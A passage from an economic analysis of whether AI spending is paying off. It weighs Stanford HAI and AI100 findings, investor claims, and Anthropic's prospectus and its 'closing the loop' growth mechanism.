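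Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, but overall employment data do not show large-scale job losses. A third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and almost half expect little or no change. Even if these reductions happen, they would not prove that the spending on AI had paid off.

Another Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), is more sceptical. In November 2026, its panel of 12 experts, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, reported that AI's effects do not yet show in national economic statistics or company returns. The panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Meanwhile, investment in data centres and chips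 has surpassed earlier booms, and Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025.

The panel also thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that frontier compute has become too expensive. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase. OpenAI's loss figures, which came out 12 days later, are evidence against a general stall in pretraining but not against a shortage of data.

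Anthropic's sales are consistent with the AI100 verdict, because a laboratory's revenue is what its customers spend, while the panel asked whether companies get their money back. Customers may pay for years before they see a return, as they reorganise work around a new tool. They may also be experimenting, and stop if no return comes. Revenue alone doesn't show which is happening.

### What investors and companies have said

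Published claims vary more than the phrase "exponential returns" suggests. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, thinks AI's business potential may be underappreciated but that infrastructure could take about ten years to pay off, according to EconoTimes. He considers the returns on that spending uncertain. Tunguz writes that the best models are "two-thirds smarter" than a year ago. This treats a score of zero on an index as no intelligence at all, so the objection about vertical scales applies. But he stresses that most tokens go to cheaper models, so he isn't promising that customers will pay for every gain.

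Companies that want investors' money make bolder claims. According to a Reuters report on Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026), the company is betting that AI will transform the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. Gruber argues that the share offering makes sense only to people who expect Anthropic to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. That is a critic's inference, and PitchBook's calculation suggests that a much more ordinary forecast could justify buying the shares.

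None of these people says that more training data alone will produce exponential returns. Altman comes closest to predicting exponential growth, and he counts compute and falling prices as well as data. Investors may be too optimistic about AI, but criticising them for believing in data alone would attribute to them a claim they have not made.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on another mechanism for faster growth, "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is the causal version of premise 5. If each model shortened the research needed for the next one, and did so by more than the model before it, progress could accelerate even if the return on data stayed logarithmic. Anthropic would still have to sell the results at a profit, and its competitors can try the same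 thing.
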